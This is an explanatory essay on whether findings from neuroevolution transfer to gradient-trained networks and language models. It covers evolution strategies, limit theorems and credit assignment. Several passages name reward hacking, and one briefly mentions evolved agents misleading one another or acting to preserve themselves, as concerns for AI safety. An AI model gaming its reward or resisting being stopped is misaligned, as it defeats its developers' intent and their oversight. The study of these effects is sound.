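# How far findings from neuroevolution transfer to gradient-trained neural networks

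## What is neuroevolution, and what would it mean for its findings to transfer?

Neuroevolution is a family of methods for training neural networks by random variation and selection. A program makes many slightly altered copies of a network, measures how well each performs a task, and builds the next round of copies from those that scored best. It never computes gradients through the network, which measure how a small change in each of the network's internal settings would affect the result. Almost all modern AI systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, learn by gradient descent, which depends on that calculation. Researchers have learned a good deal from evolved networks about what can happen when a training process selects for a score. How much of this also holds for gradient-trained networks is an open question, and the answer differs from finding to finding.

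### Weights, and one generation of search

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections that each have a number, called a weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results along with a constant of its own (the bias), applies a fixed function to the sum, and sends the result to the next neurons. Since the wiring usually stays the same during training, the weights and biases, often called just "the weights", determine what the network does. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of a textbook on the field by Risi, Tang and colleagues (2025), uses a simulated two-legged walker as an example. The walker's network takes in 24 numbers, including distance readings, joint angles and whether the feet touch the ground, and outputs four torques for its motors. Training the walker means finding weights that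 turn these inputs into sensible torques at every moment.

In a simple case, with figures from the textbook's *Introduction*, neuroevolution starts with 100 sets of random weights. The algorithm loads each set into the network, which controls the walker until the walker falls or time runs out. This run is called an episode, and the set's fitness is the total reward the walker earns during it, for instance points for distance covered. The algorithm keeps the 20 sets with the highest fitness and discards the rest. It then refills the 80 empty places by crossover, which takes each weight at random from one of two surviving parents, and by mutation, which changes some weights at random. This completes one generation, and the process repeats with the new 100 sets until one performs well enough.

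Scoring a candidate on a single run is unreliable because the walker's terrain is random, so a poor set of weights can score well by getting an easy course. Risi, Tang and colleagues therefore scored each candidate on its average over 16 runs. The resulting walker averaged more than 300 points, the threshold for solving the task, in 100 fresh trials, while the best walker selected on single runs averaged about 220 to 230. Two other settings matter throughout the field. The population size, N, is the number of mutated copies the program scores per step, and the noise scale, σ, is the size of the mutations.

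### Three forms of neuroevolution

The procedure above is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best individuals of a population and copies them with mutations, sometimes mixing two parents (crossover). *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a very plain version can train large networks to play Atari games from screen pixels. The program kept the top scorers out of about a thousand, picked parents among them at random, and added random noise to all of a parent's weights at once, without crossover. One individual passed unchanged into the next generation. To avoid choosing one that had scored well by luck, the program first ran the top ten for 30 more episodes each. The networks had over four million weights, and on 13 games they played roughly as well as the gradient-based RL methods of the time.

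NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) evolves a network's wiring along with its weights. In *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (2002), Stanley and Miikkulainen start from networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. A mutation can alter a weight, add a connection, or insert a neuron into an existing connection. NEAT permanently labels each new piece of wiring so that, when it combines two networks with different wiring, it can line up the parts that share an origin. A new neuron usually lowers a network's score at first because its weights have not yet adjusted. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species and has the members of a species share their fitness, which gives an unusual new network some generations to improve before it must compete with the whole population.

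*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) popularized a version of evolution strategies (ES) that keeps only one network. At each step the program makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy, and runs every copy for an episode. It then discards the copies and moves the original network's weights toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. With 1,440 processors in parallel, Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes.

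These forms differ in how closely they resemble gradient descent. Such and colleagues count ES as a gradient-based method, because its averaged step approximates a gradient, and present their own genetic algorithm as the truly gradient-free alternative. A finding about "evolved networks" may therefore come from a method that evolves a network's wiring over many generations, or from one that does something close to ordinary training on a fixed network.

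### Gradient descent, reinforcement learning and language models

Gradient descent changes every weight in the direction that most reduces the error. Backpropagation works backward from the output to compute how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower that error. Gradient descent is hard to beat when there is a clear error to reduce. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, Risi, Tang and colleagues report 98.9% accuracy for gradient descent, 98.1% for the best evolutionary method, 96.2% for ES and 82.4% for a simple genetic algorithm, though each figure comes from a single run.

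In reinforcement learning (RL), a network acts and receives rewards, and training makes the actions that led to better results more likely. Nearly all current RL is gradient-based. A widely used method is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which compares each action's result with a learned prediction for that situation and limits how far the network's behaviour can shift in one update. RL and neuroevolution are often used for the same tasks, such as games and robot control, so RL is a natural choice for comparison. To find better behaviour, PPO varies individual actions, whereas neuroevolution varies the weights and then tests the altered network.

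Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model to perform tasks or behave in certain ways, partly with RL. One RL method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same question, scores them against each other, and gives every token of an answer the same credit. Pretraining has no agent earning points over an episode, so most findings about evolved agents have their nearest counterpart in post-training.

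### The findings at stake

The best-known findings concern exploits, in which an evolved agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend. In RL this is called reward hacking. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts from researchers, chosen from 90 submissions. One of its four groups covers cases where the scoring rule captured something other than what the researcher wanted. The collection is good evidence that exploits occur in many laboratories and many kinds of evolving system, but it doesn't show how often, because the editors asked for surprises and picked the best ones.

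Other findings concern agents that mislead one another or act to preserve themselves. The word "deceptive" can be confusing here because neuroevolution researchers also use it for tasks, such as some mazes, where following the reward leads the search into a dead end, even though the agent deceives nobody.

A third set of findings concerns the internal structure of networks. Risi, Tang and colleagues hold that evolved networks tend to be compact and that each part has a purpose one can trace in the evolutionary history. Their example is a controller, evolved with NEAT, that balances two poles on a moving cart without being given any speeds. It needs only one hidden neuron, which has a connection back to itself and tracks whether the poles are falling toward or away from each other.

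People who worry about advanced AI are interested in these experiments because they seem to be evidence about the drives that designed selection produces. Lehman and colleagues separate two kinds of digital evolution. In one, a researcher writes a fitness function and the program breeds from the top scorers, much as a horse breeder mates the fastest horses. In the other, nobody sets a target, and digital organisms compete for memory or processor time and only need to last long enough to be copied. Training an AI system on a score its developers chose resembles the first kind, as does most neuroevolution. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) reports that much of the field's literature judges agents against fairly explicit objectives. If selection for a harmless-looking score regularly produced agents that cheat or resist being stopped, that would be worth knowing before anyone applied the same kind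 of pressure to a more capable system.

But the systems people worry about learn by gradients, and the evidence on whether that matters is mixed. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that the simplest form of neuroevolution amounts to noisy gradient descent when its mutations are very small. Salimans and colleagues, however, found that ES taught their humanoid a wide variety of gaits, including walking sideways and backward, that they never saw with TRPO, a gradient-based RL method similar to PPO. ES still matched TRPO's scores on the simulated robot tasks overall.

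### Four levels of transfer

Asking whether two methods "give the same result" is therefore too vague. Suppose engineers evolve the network of walking robot A and use gradient-based RL to train the network of an identical robot, B. Each robot is scored on how many metres it covers in a minute on a hard, level floor. The two robots can match or differ at four levels.

| Level | What would have to match | Robot A (evolved) | Robot B (gradient-trained) |
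|---|---|---|---|
| Score | The number that training raises | 50 metres | 50 metres |
| Behaviour during training | How the robot earns that number | Shuffles sideways | Strides forward |
| Internal structure | How the network produces the behaviour | One neuron keeps time like a clock and triggers each step | Several neurons read the foot sensors and trigger a step on contact |
| Behaviour in new situations | What the robot does where it never trained | On thick carpet, keeps its rhythm, trips and falls | On thick carpet, waits for contact, slows down and stays up |

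Two networks with equal scores may still differ in behavior and in computation. Even if both robots strode forward in the same way, one network could rely on a clock and the other on its foot sensors. Watching the robots on the hard floor would not reveal this difference, but watching them on the carpet would. It is safer to infer matching behavior from matching computation, because two networks that carry out the same computation will behave alike on every floor, whichever method produced them.

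Comparing the internal structure of networks takes some care, because two networks can be arranged differently and still compute the same thing. Stanley and Miikkulainen point out that three hidden neurons can appear in six different orders without changing what the network computes, and that n neurons can appear in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). A difference in wiring therefore counts only if reordering the neurons can't remove it. Even then, the networks may behave identically, since two different computations can lead to the same action in every situation a robot will ever meet.

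The fourth level matters most for safety, because a deployed system will meet situations that its training did not include, and its developers want to know beforehand what it will do in them. Evidence at this level is also the hardest to get, because someone has to think of a situation like the carpet before anyone can test it.

### The shared-cause test

Whether a finding from neuroevolution should transfer depends on what caused it. If the cause was the task, the scoring rule or the network, which both methods have in common, the finding should also appear in gradient-trained systems. It should not transfer if the cause is specific to evolutionary search, such as breeding from whole individuals, mutations that add connections, or random drift (changes in weights that come from noise in the search rather than from selection).

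Suppose each of the two robots were scored by the furthest point that any part of its body reached. A tall robot could then gain a metre or two by toppling forward. The flaw is in the scoring rule, and any method that finds toppling before it finds a way to walk will reinforce toppling.

By contrast, NEAT's tendency to produce compact networks should not be expected to transfer to gradient descent on a large fixed network. Stanley and Miikkulainen attribute this compactness to NEAT's minimal starting point, because populations that begin with random wiring carry unnecessary neurons from the outset and recombination does not favor removing them. A large fixed network has no such starting point, so their explanation gives no reason to expect it to end up small and legible. The same is true of neuroevolution when the wiring is fixed. Such and colleagues evolved the weights of a four-million-weight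 network that an earlier team had designed for gradient-based RL, and its wiring did not shrink. The difference the textbook describes between evolved and deep-learning networks therefore depends on whether the wiring is grown or fixed.

Many cases are less clear-cut, because a cause that both methods share may have an effect under only one of them. Milano and Nolfi (2022), in *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained simulated walkers with ES and PPO, using the same reward for both, which included a bonus for staying upright. On two of the tasks, the ES-trained agents stood still and collected the bonus. The PPO-trained agents got further with the bonus than without it, when they fell over after a few steps. Milano and Nolfi think this is probably because PPO adds large random variations to every action during training and because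 the two methods explore differently.

Their networks also differed, with 64 internal neurons for ES and two layers of 256 for PPO, so network size is another possible explanation. This problem is hard to avoid. Salimans and colleagues had to add a normalisation step to their Atari networks before ES would work reliably, because in some games the randomly altered copies tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen. Using the same network for both methods may handicap one of them, but if experimenters tune the network to each method, they can't be certain that the search method caused the difference in results.

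## When does selecting among mutants amount to following a gradient?

If selecting small random mutations by score moves a network's weights in the same direction as backpropagation would, many findings about evolved networks should also hold for gradient-trained ones. Researchers have proved several results showing such a match. All of them require very small mutations, and most don't cover methods that combine parents or change a network's wiring.

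### How ES estimates a slope

Let F(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ. ES draws noise ε, one random number per weight from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores the mutant θ + σε. The quantity that ES raises is the average score of all such mutants:

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε)

ES can find the gradient of J without differentiating F. The mutants form a cloud around θ. Moving the centre of the cloud does not change the score at any given point; it changes only how often mutants land there. For a bell-shaped cloud, the relative gain in probability per unit of movement is ε/σ, where ε is the noise that leads from the centre to the point in question. Weighting each score by this gain gives the ES estimator:

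∇J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) × ε / σ

In practice the program multiplies each mutant's score by its noise, takes the mean over N mutants and divides by σ.

Suppose a network has a single weight x and the score F(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3. The search is at x = 0 with σ = 0.1, and the noise is +1 for one mutant and −1 for the other. The mutants are then at 0.1 and −0.1, and they score −8.41 and −9.61. Multiplying each score by its noise gives −8.41 and +9.61, which have a mean of 0.6. Dividing that mean by σ gives a slope of 6, which matches the derivative of F at 0, −2 × (0 − 3) = 6.

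Neither mutant alone gives a good estimate of the slope. The one at 0.1 gives −84.1, which has the wrong sign, and the one at −0.1 gives +96.1. Subtracting the parent's score of −9 from both scores first changes the estimates to 5.9 and 6.1. Without such a correction, it takes a great many mutants to average out the noise.

The answer is exact here because F is a parabola, and averaging a parabola over noise lowers it by σ² everywhere, leaving its slope unchanged. With σ = 1, the two mutants score −4 and −16, and the slope is again 6. On a bumpier curve, J and F can have quite different slopes, and the difference tends to grow with σ.

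Finite differences, an older numerical method, nudges the input and divides the change in output by the size of the nudge. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues proved in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) that ES and a version of this method with random nudges give nearly the same estimate in networks with many weights. The length of a random nudge to n weights is almost always close to σ√n, so dividing by the length, as finite differences does, merely rescales the result. They add that the shared estimate matches the true gradient only if σ is small. This condition is hard to meet in a large network. With 3.3 million weights, noise of σ = 0.002 per weight moves each mutant a distance of about 3.6.

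### Accepting or rejecting one mutant at a time

Whitelam and colleagues studied an even simpler search, with one network instead of a population. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights and computes the new loss U, where lower is better. It keeps the mutant if the loss has not risen, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss has risen by ΔU. A larger β makes selection stricter.

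When mutations are very small, U is nearly linear around the current network. Half of all mutations lower U, and the program keeps all of them. The other half raise U, and the program rejects a few of these, more often when the increase is larger. If it kept every mutation, the moves would cancel out on average. The rejections leave a small surplus of moves that lower U, so the average move per trial is −(βσ²/2)∇U. This is gradient descent with a learning rate (the factor that sets the step length) of βσ²/2.

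Each trial also changes the weights at random. For the earlier parabola, (x − 3)², with β = 1 and σ = 0.01, the average move from x = 0 is 0.0003 toward the optimum, while a typical random change is 0.01. The total movement toward 3 grows in proportion to the number of trials, but the total random movement grows only with the square root of that number. The two are equal after about 1,100 trials, and after that the gradient increasingly dominates.

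If the program accepts only mutants that are no worse than their parent, the average move still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The acceptance rule therefore determines which kind of gradient descent the search resembles.

The proof is exact only as the mutation size goes to zero, so Whitelam and colleagues checked it with finite mutations. They trained a network of 90 weights to reproduce a sine wave, once by gradient descent and 1,000 times by mutation. Single runs fluctuated around the gradient-descent path, and their average stayed close to it weight by weight, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. The average of 100 runs also matched gradient descent for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights. When they sometimes accepted harmful mutations (β = 1,000), single runs looked little like the gradient-descent path,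 but the average of 1,000 runs still roughly followed it.

With mutations a thousand times larger, the deep network's evolution no longer matched gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues describe a middle range of mutation sizes in which a search leaves the gradient-descent path but still learns, and a higher range in which the steps are too large for it to learn in a reasonable time. An evolved network's success at a task is therefore no evidence that its weights followed the gradient.

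### What a larger population buys

ES with small noise also behaves like gradient descent with noise added. *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhang, Clune and Stanley, 2017) measured how much noise, using a network of 3.3 million weights trained to recognise handwritten digits, a task where backpropagation supplies the exact gradient for comparison. With σ = 0.002 and 10,000 mutants per step, the ES estimate had a correlation of only 3.9% with the true gradient. Even exact gradients from different random batches of 50 images had an average correlation of only 39% with each other. After 2,000 steps, ES nevertheless reached 96.99% accuracy, against 98.69% for gradient descent.

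Zhang and colleagues then ran gradient descent with just enough random noise added to each step to lower its correlation with the true gradient to the ES level. The learning curve was almost identical to that of ES, including the small wiggles. Noisy gradient descent runs much faster than ES, so they used it to predict how larger populations would perform. With a correlation of 20%, it reached 98.99% after 40,000 steps, close to the 99.11% of plain gradient descent. ES itself needed about 274,000 mutants per step to reach a correlation of 20%. That is 27 times as many mutants for five times the correlation, roughly as expected, since random errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples.

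The match is only in accuracy. The task also suited small mutations, because a given network always gets the same score on the same images. Zhang and colleagues expect tasks with random environments to need a larger σ, so that the effect of a mutation can be distinguished from chance variation between episodes, and a larger σ takes ES further from the gradient.

Genetic algorithms need a different argument because they keep the best mutants instead of averaging over all of them. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, give one for algorithms that score each mutant separately and greedily keep the best. On a small enough patch of a smooth landscape, the best point within a fixed distance is straight uphill, where a gradient step of that length would land. With enough random mutants, one lands close to that point. The result holds as the learning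 rate goes to zero and the population grows without limit.

Kucharavy and colleagues include in this class the plain genetic algorithm that Such and colleagues ran on Atari games. They exclude ES and any genetic algorithm that recombines parents. Real runs are far from the limit because hardly any random mutation points near the gradient in a network with many weights. Gradient descent in practice is also some way from the limit, and Kucharavy and colleagues cite evidence that large learning rates are critical to how well gradient-trained networks handle new data.

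### Natural selection and the shape of the noise

Similar reasoning applies to an idealised form of natural selection. Suppose an organism divides into a perfect copy and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the ancestor of all later generations. Suppose also that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and that a fitter mutant is more likely to become the ancestor. The parts of successful mutations perpendicular to the fitness gradient then cancel out on average, so the average successful mutation points up the gradient. The result extends to a population if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. It also holds for sexual reproduction if genes eventually mix throughout the population, because the effects of tiny mutations add up. These results assume a continuous genome of fixed length and a fitness function that does not depend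 on what other organisms do.

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) derives a related result for asexual populations from standard equations of population genetics. Its framework, Darwinian Lineage Simulations, treats a lineage as a small cloud of genotypes with variance V. Each generation, the centre of the cloud moves by V times the gradient of the logarithm of fitness, so V acts as a learning rate. Mutation adds a fixed amount, μ², to the variance each generation. A lineage founded by one individual therefore has a variance of 0, then μ², then 2μ², and its steps lengthen in proportion for a given gradient.

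The cloud soon becomes too wide for one local slope to describe the landscape beneath it. The simulation therefore follows only a randomly chosen part of the lineage, and this random choice shifts the centre. Grimmer proves that the variance of the shift equals the variance that the choice removes. To keep V constant, for instance, the choice must add noise of variance μ² to the centre every generation.

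Gradient descent with exactly this noise is a valid simulation of an asexual population, and so are several refinements of it. Adam, a widely used variant with momentum from earlier steps, is valid only if its momentum term is changed. Ordinary training doesn't add this noise, so Grimmer's result connects evolution to a modified form of the gradient descent that developers use.

This difference in noise can affect how the weights move. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples, so its noise depends on which examples are in the batch. Suppose that the average error has no slope in either of two weights, but that every example that pushes one of them up also pushes the other up. Batch noise will then move the two weights up and down together, but symmetrical mutations will move them independently, because a mutation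 that raises one and lowers the other is as likely as one that raises both, and neither affects the score. The close match that Zhang and colleagues found does not show that the difference is unimportant, because they scored their mutants on the same batches of images that they used for gradient descent, so ES had the batch noise too.

Natural selection can also have structured noise. If each generation meets a random mix of conditions, two traits that help in the same conditions will rise and fall together. Whether this noise matches the noise in gradient training depends on how the environment varies, which the limit theorems do not specify.

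A more basic objection is that equivalence in this limit is too easy to achieve. When mutations are tiny and symmetrical, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any search that uses the score must follow the slope on average. By that standard most optimizers are equivalent, including plain gradient descent and Adam, which differ greatly in speed and produce networks with different properties. A defender of the equivalence can reply that such differences do not matter for broad conclusions, such as that selecting agents for achieving something need not produce agents that want it.

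Both sides have a point, depending on the conclusion one wants to draw. The shape of the noise hardly matters to the claim that both methods will exploit a flawed score. It can matter a great deal to a claim about which of many equally good networks a method ends up with, since the score has no slope between them. Grimmer gives an extreme case, a maze with flat corridors, deadly walls and higher fitness beyond the exit. Plain gradient descent would never move in the corridors because the gradient there is zero, but a population spreads along them by mutation alone until some members get out.

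### Mixed parents and new wiring

Whitelam and colleagues state that their result does not apply to methods that mix networks or change their wiring. For example, two connections in a row with weights a and b multiply a signal by a × b, so the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both pass it on unchanged. Mixing these two parents can produce (1, −1), which reverses the signal. If the task is to pass the signal on unchanged, both parents are already at an optimum, where the gradient is zero, and no small uphill step from either would reach the child. In the idealised version of natural selection, mixing is harmless only because the parents are nearly identical.

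The theorems don't cover changes to a network's wiring, because a gradient is defined only for a fixed set of weights. In the sine-wave network, each hidden neuron has three weights of its own, so adding a neuron takes the network from 90 weights to 93, and the gradient for the original 90 has no entries for the new three. A method like NEAT can still include small weight mutations, and Whitelam and colleagues point out that this part of the search will approximate gradient descent if the acceptance rule is suitable.

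### Large mutations smooth the landscape

With large mutations, ES still follows a gradient, but it is the gradient of J, the average over the cloud, and J can peak in different places from F. Suppose the score has a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w as one weight varies. Averaging over noise of size σ reduces the peak's height to h × w / √(w² + σ²). The table applies this formula to a narrow spike and a broad hill.

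| Noise σ | Spike (height 10, width 0.1) | Hill (height 6, width 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

Once σ exceeds about 0.13, the hill is higher than the spike, even though the best single network is still on the spike. Where a run ends also depends on where it starts. At σ = 1 the spike remains as a low bump about as wide as the noise, and a search that starts on it may stay there if the hill is far away.

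In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect on artificial landscapes with two weights. One was shaped like a doughnut, with a high-scoring ring around a hole that scored zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole, because most mutants around that point landed on the ring. The network at the centre of the cloud, which a developer would normally keep, therefore had the worst possible score. With σ = 0.002, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as finite differences with tiny nudges did.

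Results on other landscapes were mixed. On a ridge that rose but became narrower, ES with large noise got stuck partway because too many mutants fell off the sides, while finite differences followed the ridge to the end. ES with large noise crossed a gap of zero score that stopped finite differences. Finite differences with momentum also crossed the gap, but they went over a cliff in a landscape with nothing on the far side. ES stayed back from the cliff because none of its mutants had found a higher score beyond it.

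To see whether this matters for real networks, Lehman and colleagues used ES, a genetic algorithm and the gradient-based method TRPO to train controllers with about 167,000 weights for a simulated humanoid. They took ten controllers from each method, all scoring about 6,000, made 1,000 noisy copies of each and compared the copies' median score with the original's. Despite their similar original scores, the ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others under noise of σ = 0.02, the amount ES had used in training.

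The genetic algorithm's networks were the most fragile. They did worse than the TRPO networks even under the much weaker noise (σ = 0.00224) used in their own training, and larger mutations had made that training unstable. Robustness to weight noise therefore does not separate evolved networks from gradient-trained ones, since the gradient-trained networks fell between two kinds of evolved network, as one would expect if the robustness came from averaging over a wide cloud of perturbed weights rather than from mutation and selection.

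Raisbeck and colleagues object that the two-dimensional pictures are misleading, because the difference between ES and finite differences fades as the number of weights grows. But their finite differences use changes to the weights as large as the ES noise, whereas those of Lehman and colleagues are tiny. Both groups accept that ES departs from the true gradient when σ is large enough, but they disagree on whether this happens in practice. Raisbeck and colleagues doubt that ES would still work well at such a σ. The humanoid results are evidence against this view, since the gap in robustness appeared at a σ that Salimans and colleagues had chosen for performance. This evidence is not conclusive, because TRPO differs from ES in more than its lack of weight noise. A better control would be ES with a much smaller σ, but the humanoid's scores vary so much between episodes that they could hide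 the effects of small mutations.

How this robustness affects behaviour is less clear. Lehman and colleagues suggest that networks that tolerate noise in their weights might also tolerate noise in their surroundings, but they did not test this. Smoothing could also steer ES away from exploits that work only with finely tuned weights, but not from exploits that many different weight settings can produce.

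### From a limit theorem to a prediction about behaviour

Whitelam and colleagues conclude that where the correspondence holds, the two methods produce the same network, which will therefore generalise in the same way. Findings would then transfer at all four levels, including behaviour in new situations. If an evolved robot shuffles sideways because the slope of its score leads to shuffling from its starting weights, gradient descent on the same score from the same weights should lead to shuffling too. The two robots should also behave alike on a surface not used in training, such as carpet.

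The theorems compare two ways of descending a single function, so they apply only when selection and gradient descent optimize the same score. They therefore do not apply when comparing agents evolved to cover distance or win games with a language model's pretraining.

In the sine-wave experiment, gradient descent closely matched an average over 1,000 evolved networks, but people study and deploy single networks. Noise pushes each run off the average path, and selection corrects these deviations only where they lower the score. The starting weights and the noise therefore decide between networks that score equally well, such as the clock-driven walker and the one that reads its foot sensors. So at realistic mutation sizes, the theorems are better for predicting the score, and any behaviour that earns it, than for predicting a network's internal structure or how it behaves in new situations.

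Experimenters can test whether the theorems apply to an evolved agent by shrinking the mutations, without computing a gradient. Once mutations are small enough, shrinking them further slows the search but doesn't change its average path. If an agent with fixed wiring and no crossover still finds the same exploit as its mutations shrink, gradient descent on the same score will probably find it too. If the exploit disappears, large mutations helped cause it, and there is much less reason to expect it from a gradient-trained agent.

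## What difference does it make that selection sees only the score of a whole episode?

Neuroevolution selects on whole episodes, much as natural selection acts on whole lives. When an evolved walker trips and falls, its score drops, but the score does not show which step or which weight was at fault. Gradient descent adjusts every weight separately and, in pretraining, gives feedback on every token. Of these two differences, only the separate adjustment of weights holds for all gradient training.

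Temporal credit assignment means working out which action deserves the credit for a result. Structural credit assignment means working out which weight does. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives a formula in which they appear as separate factors. In supervised training, PPO and GRPO alike, the update has this form:

change in weights = step size × average over tokens of c × ∇ log π(token)

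Here π(token) is the probability that the model gives to a token after reading everything before it. The gradient ∇ log π, which backpropagation computes for each weight, is the structural credit. The coefficient c sets how hard training pushes the token up or down. It carries the temporal credit, because it can differ from token to token. The ES update has neither factor:

change in weights = step size × average over mutants of z × ε

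In this formula, z is a mutant's score in standard deviations from the population's mean, and ε is its random noise. The formula has no term for individual tokens, and only the noise distinguishes one weight from another.

### One wrong step under four procedures

Suppose a language model answers an arithmetic question in 100 tokens, and the 60th token is wrong because the model calculates 7 × 8 as 54. The rest of the working is sound, but the final answer is wrong. The table shows the training signal under four procedures. The figures are invented, and the rows do not share a scale.

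| Procedure | Signal at the wrong token | Signal at the other 99 tokens | Structural credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training | 0.95 toward "56" | 0.1 each toward the right token | Yes |
| RL with a value estimate | −0.5 | −0.1 in total | Yes |
| GRPO | −0.77 | −0.77 each | Yes |
| ES | None of its own | None of their own | No: one score, −0.82, for the whole network |

In next-token training, the model reads a correct answer and predicts each token from the ones before it. Suppose it gives the right token a probability of 0.9 everywhere except at the 60th position, where it gives "56" only 0.05. The gradient on the right token's logit has a magnitude of one minus the token's probability, so it is 0.95 at the 60th position and 0.1 at the others. Because each position has its own target, there is no delayed result to trace back to an earlier choice. Backpropagation then assigns structural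 credit by computing how each weight affects the loss.

In RL with a learned value estimate, such as PPO, a second network estimates the reward that an unfinished answer will eventually earn. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this value, V, is the chance of success. The credit for a step, called its advantage, is V after the step minus V before it. Suppose V is 0.6 until the mistake and 0.1 afterwards. The wrong token then gets −0.5, and the remaining −0.1 falls on later tokens as it becomes certain that the answer is wrong. If the estimates are good, this method gives both kinds of credit.

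GRPO has no value network. Suppose it samples eight equally long answers to the question, and three are right. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so every token of a right answer gets +1.29 and every token of a wrong one gets −0.77. In a wrong answer with 99 sound tokens and one mistaken token, all 100 get the same penalty. Comparing answers corrects much of this. If all eight begin with the same line, that line gets +1.29 three times and −0.77 five times, which cancel out, while the mistake gets only negative values. GRPO doesn't work out which tokens within an answer made it right or wrong, but backpropagation still computes how each weight contributed to the tokens.

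In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used ES to fine-tune language models. Their program scores 30 mutated copies of the model per step, and every copy chooses its most probable token at each position. If 12 copies get the question right, each wrong copy has a standardised score of −0.82. The program moves every weight in the opposite direction to that copy's noise, scaling all the noise by the same factor, so weights with larger noise move further, whichever weights caused the mistake. Only averaging over many copies separates the changes that help from those that don't.

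The contrast with evolution is therefore greatest for pretraining, where each token has its own target, and smaller for RL that rewards only the final outcome. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how both GRPO and ES standardise scores within a group. GRPO then backpropagates the standardised scores through one network, whereas ES computes the weight change directly from them. ES differs from gradient training in every case because it lacks structural credit assignment.

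Outcome-only RL resembles selection in another way. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives that, during such training, the probability of a whole answer changes in proportion to its current probability times a fitness-like term, plus noise. This is close to the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how the shares of competing variants change. But the fitness term adds up rewards from many sampled answers, so one answer can become more likely because a related one succeeded. Lineages don't benefit from each other's success in this way when a population consists of separate genomes that reproduce without mixing.

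### Noise in the actions or noise in the weights

RL and ES both have to learn by trial and error what scores well, because backpropagation cannot run through a game or physical environment whose workings are unknown. PPO and GRPO draw new noise for every action, whereas ES draws noise for the weights only once per episode.

Salimans and colleagues argue that this gives ES an advantage in long episodes. In its simplest form, a policy gradient (the estimate behind PPO and GRPO) is R × Σ ∇ log π(action), where R is the episode's total reward and the sum runs over its T actions. If R depends only weakly on any single action, the variance of this estimate is roughly the variance of R times the variance of the sum. The sum has T uncorrelated terms, so its variance grows almost in proportion to T. The corresponding ES estimate is R × ε/σ, where ε is a single draw of noise however long the episode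 lasts.

Lengthening answers from 100 tokens to 10,000 would thus raise the variance of the policy gradient about a hundredfold, and training would need about a hundred times as many answers for an equally precise step. The variance of the ES estimate would not change, provided R varied as much as before. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose controller acts 200 times a second instead of 20.

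RL methods can reduce this variance by discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, or by using value estimates. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 1,000 steps away for 0.004%. Salimans and colleagues warn that discounting can bias the gradient when actions have long-lasting effects, and that value estimates can bias it when they are inaccurate.

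ES pays for this advantage elsewhere, since ε has one component for every weight and the total variance of the estimate grows with the size of the network. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, compared the two costs. They proved upper bounds on the number of samples that a simple version of each method needs to reach a point where the score is nearly flat. Let d be the number of weights, p the number of dimensions of an action (such as the number of motors), H the number of steps in an episode, and δ the squared slope that counts as flat enough. Leaving out constants, the bounds are:

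- d²/δ³ for noise in the weights
- p²H⁴/δ⁴ for noise in the actions

Doubling the number of weights quadruples the first bound, and doubling the length of the episode multiplies the second by 16. The number of weights does not appear in the bound for action noise because the program can compute exactly how each weight affects each action (structural credit) and only has to search for better actions.

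Vemula and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. In one, a network with 21,840 weights guessed handwritten digits and received +1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. Each episode was a single guess, and action noise did better than weight noise. They also trained two simulated robots, a swimmer and a running "half-cheetah", whose linear controllers had 16 and 102 weights. With the same number of samples, action noise did better in short episodes, but weight noise overtook it as episodes grew longer and kept its lead up to 200 steps.

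These upper bounds give a number of samples that is sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. Reading the bounds as requirements would rule out ES for language models, since d² is about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion weights. Yet Qiu and colleagues used ES with only 30 copies per step to raise the accuracy of a model that size on an arithmetic puzzle from 31.2% to 66.8%. Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding a linear model every input twice doubles its weights without making the problem harder. The number of weights can therefore be a poor guide to difficulty, although it still affects how much of an ES step follows the gradient.

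### Token-level credit in language models

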